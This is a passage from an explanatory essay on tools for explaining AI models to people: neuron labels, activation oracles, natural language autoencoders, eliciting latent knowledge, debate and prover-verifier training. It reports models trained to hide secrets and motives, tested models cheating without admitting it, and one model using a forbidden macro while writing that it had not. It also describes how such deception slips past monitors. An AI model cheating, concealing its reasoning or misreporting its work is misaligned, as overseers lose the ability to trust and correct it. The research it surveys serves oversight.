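The complaint has more force against real models, which, unlike an oracle, can fail without warning. In Flint's imagined society without Newtonian mechanics, the network might predict the planets' motions as well as Newton's law does, but that success would give nobody a reason to trust its predictions for a spacecraft that fires its engines halfway to the Moon. People who knew the law could plan such a flight before anyone had made one.

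## Using AI systems to explain models to people

People who can't follow a model directly could ask another AI system to examine it and report in plain English. The report might be short and use only familiar words, but it would be hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what a pattern of activations means.

### Labels for neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each neuron, GPT-4 received short texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a label such as "references to films". It then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the label alone. A label scored 1 if the predictions matched the real activations perfectly and about 0 if the two were unrelated. More than 1,000 neurons got a label that scored at least 0.8, but most labels scored poorly.

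Researchers later labelled the features from sparse autoencoders in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats the OpenAI team's warning that the score can't show whether a label describes what a neuron does or only something correlated with it. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "shall" and GPT-4 labels it "legal language". The label would predict the neuron's activity well on texts where "shall" appears mostly in contracts, but badly on Victorian novels.

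### Asking an oracle

A label describes what a neuron does in general, but an investigator often wants to know what a model represents at one moment. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by retraining copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. Early in the oracle's calculation, software adds each activation at its placeholder.

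The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the studied model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in many, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

The main tests used models that researchers had trained to conceal information. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier tool 52%. In another test, the team trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's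 name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for the openly available models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These scores are low, but the prompt contained none of the facts, so the oracle must have got some of them from the activations.

Most uses don't rule out guessing so clearly. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on safety-related tasks. An AI judge rated 49.4% of the answers in one set as vague or generic. A more revealing test used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers took the same neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

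The oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, or it may answer from its own knowledge. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than it did with them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites other research showing that existing tests of such translators can be solved from the conversation alone.

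Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions and supplied activations from several layers. On their own tests, where 0 means no better than chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also found that some of the earlier failures were less complete than they looked. On a task about whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right half the time, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But when a true case was compared with a false one, the oracle leaned more towards "yes" on the true case 83% of the time.

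A simple way to make the answers more reliable is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time and the kept answers 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the items had an answer that met this threshold. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because an oracle that makes a consistent error would repeat it all ten times.

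### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Someone who asks an oracle whether a model is hiding something must already have thought of that possibility, and the question may suggest the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that needs no question. A verbaliser describes an activation in a few short passages of English, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

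This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The team now starts by training both parts on summaries written by Claude, and penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from the summaries' style.

The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. The team could read these faulty examples directly, so the finding did not depend on trusting the verbaliser.

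The team also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. A description taken at the end of the first line of a couplet suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

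Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which AI auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the autoencoders' descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, which is too often for them to certify a model.

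Many details in the descriptions are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the standard method, unsupported details increase even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a different training signal that limits this increase.

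Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction objective itself, because a successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book but gives very little information about its plot.

Šekrst and Geld apply this to one of Anthropic's results. The descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs of recognition. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations reflected only that a prompt looked artificial. This seems right, and it matters because a model that notices an odd style without concluding anything from it has no reason to behave better than usual.

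An obvious remedy is to penalise false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that applying this penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Adding it only in a short final phase worked better. But the AI judge that applied the penalty could check only claims about the text, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an investigator most wants to rely on.

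### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, presents the best-known version of this problem, building on Christiano's earlier work on inaccessible information. In its example, an AI system operates the doors, cameras and robot arms of a vault that holds a diamond. A trained model, called the predictor, takes a plan of action and forecasts what the cameras will show. People approve the plan if the forecast video shows the diamond in its place.

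Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would show nothing wrong. The predictor might well represent the theft internally, since it has to work out what happens in the vault to forecast the video.

To extract this knowledge, researchers add a reporter that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well on these cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers agree whenever people are right, so a training set of such cases can't distinguish them. They disagree when the picture is in front of the camera, because the human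 simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

The center proposes a fix and then looks for any plausible situation in which it fails. In one proposal, AI assistants help people analyse plans and run experiments. People can then label harder cases correctly, including the thief's picture, and a reporter that imitates unaided people gets those wrong.

The counterexample is a reporter that imitates people who have help from their assistants. It passes every test that those people can set. It fails only on tampering that would fool them even with help, but the predictor may have information about such tampering. Gradient descent can find a useful regularity that no human or machine has explained, and a thief's method might depend on one. The proposal therefore comes with no guarantee, but it could still catch most thieves, because better assistants leave fewer ways to fool people.

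The center ran a contest for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem remained open.

Experiments on simpler versions have been more encouraging. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple detectors could often still recover the right answer from the models' activations. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the models' performance in untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. People could check the answers to these questions, so the study provides little evidence about knowledge that people don't have.

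In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't supervise. Some of these methods use no human answers, and others train on easy questions in the hope that the results carry over to hard ones. They built datasets around three difficulties that such methods would face in practice. No method or combination they tried did reliably well on all three.

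### Two explainers and a judge

A person who can't check an explanation alone might be able to with help from a competing AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each wins only by convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one debater claims that a billion numbers add up to 7,000, when the true total is 6,999. The judge can't add a billion numbers. The opponent asks the first debater for the total of each half. If the two totals add up to 7,000, at least one of them must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong total and asks again. After 30 rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge learns that the claim was false by checking 30 small additions and one number.

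The same idea works for some of the hard queries about models. To answer "Are there three inputs that guarantee a refusal, whatever the others are?", one debater names three inputs, and the other looks for an applicant who has those three inputs and still gets the loan. The judge then runs the model on that applicant. With one message from one side, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in NP. With a claim and a reply, the judge can settle any question in Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, the class that contains this one, and more rounds extend the range further. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

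The theorem assumes perfect debaters, but finding the applicant who gets the loan can take far too much computation even for a machine. In a debate, the debaters do this search instead of the judge, but it is no easier. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right, which is a safer assumption when the judge has to look up a number than when the judge has to decide whether some advice is manipulative.

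In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described another weakness, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater presents an argument with a thousand plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only insist that some step is wrong, and the judge finds nothing wrong with any of them. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate in which one side estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than the opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

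The table gives results from two experiments. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, which were either random or chosen by two debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could quote from them.

| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
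| Program that sees 4 pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Program that sees 6 pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Language model that hasn't read the story | 48% | 76% |
| People who haven't read the story | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for, at least in this setting.

These judges lacked information but not ability, since any of the people could have understood the story if allowed to read it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, where a weaker language model judged stronger ones with no text hidden. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, but the results were mixed when compared with letting the judge answer alone. The second comparison is more relevant to people who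 face a model they can't follow. All of these debaters were also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Training explanations to be checkable

An explainer can also learn to write for its checker. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller model, the verifier, to check. In its helpful role, the prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role, for wrong ones that it accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the process.

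When a prover was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Training the prover against a small verifier avoided this. People also became better at judging the solutions, even though no people took part in the training. However, this prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correctness.

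This is good evidence that training can make explanations easier to follow, and that this doesn't happen by itself. But the researchers could reward the helpful prover and train the verifier because they knew the correct answer to every problem. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's goals, so a verifier trained on those questions would learn whatever its trainers believed, as the human simulator does.

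### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Until now, people have often been able to follow a model's reasoning without another AI system to explain it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is still the most informative signal for monitoring them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why difficult reasoning should appear there. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. For a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

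Models differ in how much they can compute before each token. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The earlier *Loss of Oversight*, by the institute's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews with experts in May to describe how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor.

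The change matters because anyone can read written reasoning, and it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. UK AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

Translators can recover some of what a model's written output leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. It gave no reason for this in its written output, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

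A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation. For a task a million tokens long, it would write 500 million tokens, which would take a person about three years to read without sleep. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the amount of text by describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. This helped reveal when a model had invented a fact, because the sign of invention lasted for several tokens. However, it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one token. The institute says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

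Debate and prover-verifier training don't depend on seeing a model's reasoning, because the model can write a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way. That is enough for a theorem, where only the proof matters, but not for the question "Why did you do that?", since an argument that the action was reasonable might have nothing to do with what caused it.

### The model as a teacher

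Most of these methods give everyone the same explanation, whatever they already know. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a model teaches a person to understand it better through a long conversation. The model takes the initiative, keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations accordingly.

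Their examples are hypothetical. A version of AlphaZero that could talk to grandmasters might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then choose suitable puzzles and answer the player's questions. A researcher could also talk to a model while altering its activations, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and compare the model's account with the effect of each change. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to stay consistent, but it would expose only lies that the chosen changes happened to contradict.

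Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and that direct inspection is better suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models. Missing some behaviour matters little when the goal is to teach chess, but it is a serious problem for an inspector, because the model under suspicion would be selecting what the inspector learns about it.

Evaluation is also difficult because a student's replies change the lesson, so no two people get the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for students, but the experiment on finding faults in circuits gives some reason for caution. Ai and colleagues found that AI judges gave high scores to explanations that didn't help people learn. For one lesson, some of the high-scoring explanations made the critical mistake of ignoring how the circuit was connected. An AI teacher trained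 to please such judges, or to satisfy its students, might learn to sound clear without helping people learn.

### Understanding or only the feeling of it

People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. A fluent explanation of a model from an AI system could produce the same false confidence, and readers may not notice it if they never have to explain the model themselves.

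An explanation can look convincing even if it barely depends on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an image model's output. When they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones, some of the highlighted pictures hardly changed.

A better test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a new situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in models and investigates it by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. The program's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what the program did with them. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.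 The explanation that the names misled the model is very simple, but it lets people predict that changing the names will make the mistake less common, and anyone can check that prediction.

The researchers then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions in tests with two studied models and predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated only 0.6% of the time that one caused the other. A reader who saw all the relevant topics named could wrongly feel that the behaviour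 made sense.

The tools had helped auditors find secrets that researchers had planted in models, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. In this test, the conversation may already have contained most of the useful clues. The predictors were also AI systems, so the test didn't measure how much the tools would have helped people.

A test with people could use a placebo, as medical trials do. Everyone would read the same conversation, predict the effect of several edits, and say how confident they were. Some would get no explanation, some would get the translator's real explanation, and some would get an equally fluent one made from the wrong activations. If the real explanation raised both confidence and accuracy while the placebo raised only confidence, people would have learned something about the model. If the two had the same effect, the real explanation would have made people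 feel they understood the model without improving their understanding.

The people should take the test again a week later, on new edits and without the translator. Someone who can predict the model's behavior only while consulting another AI system has a useful tool but hasn't learned how the model works.
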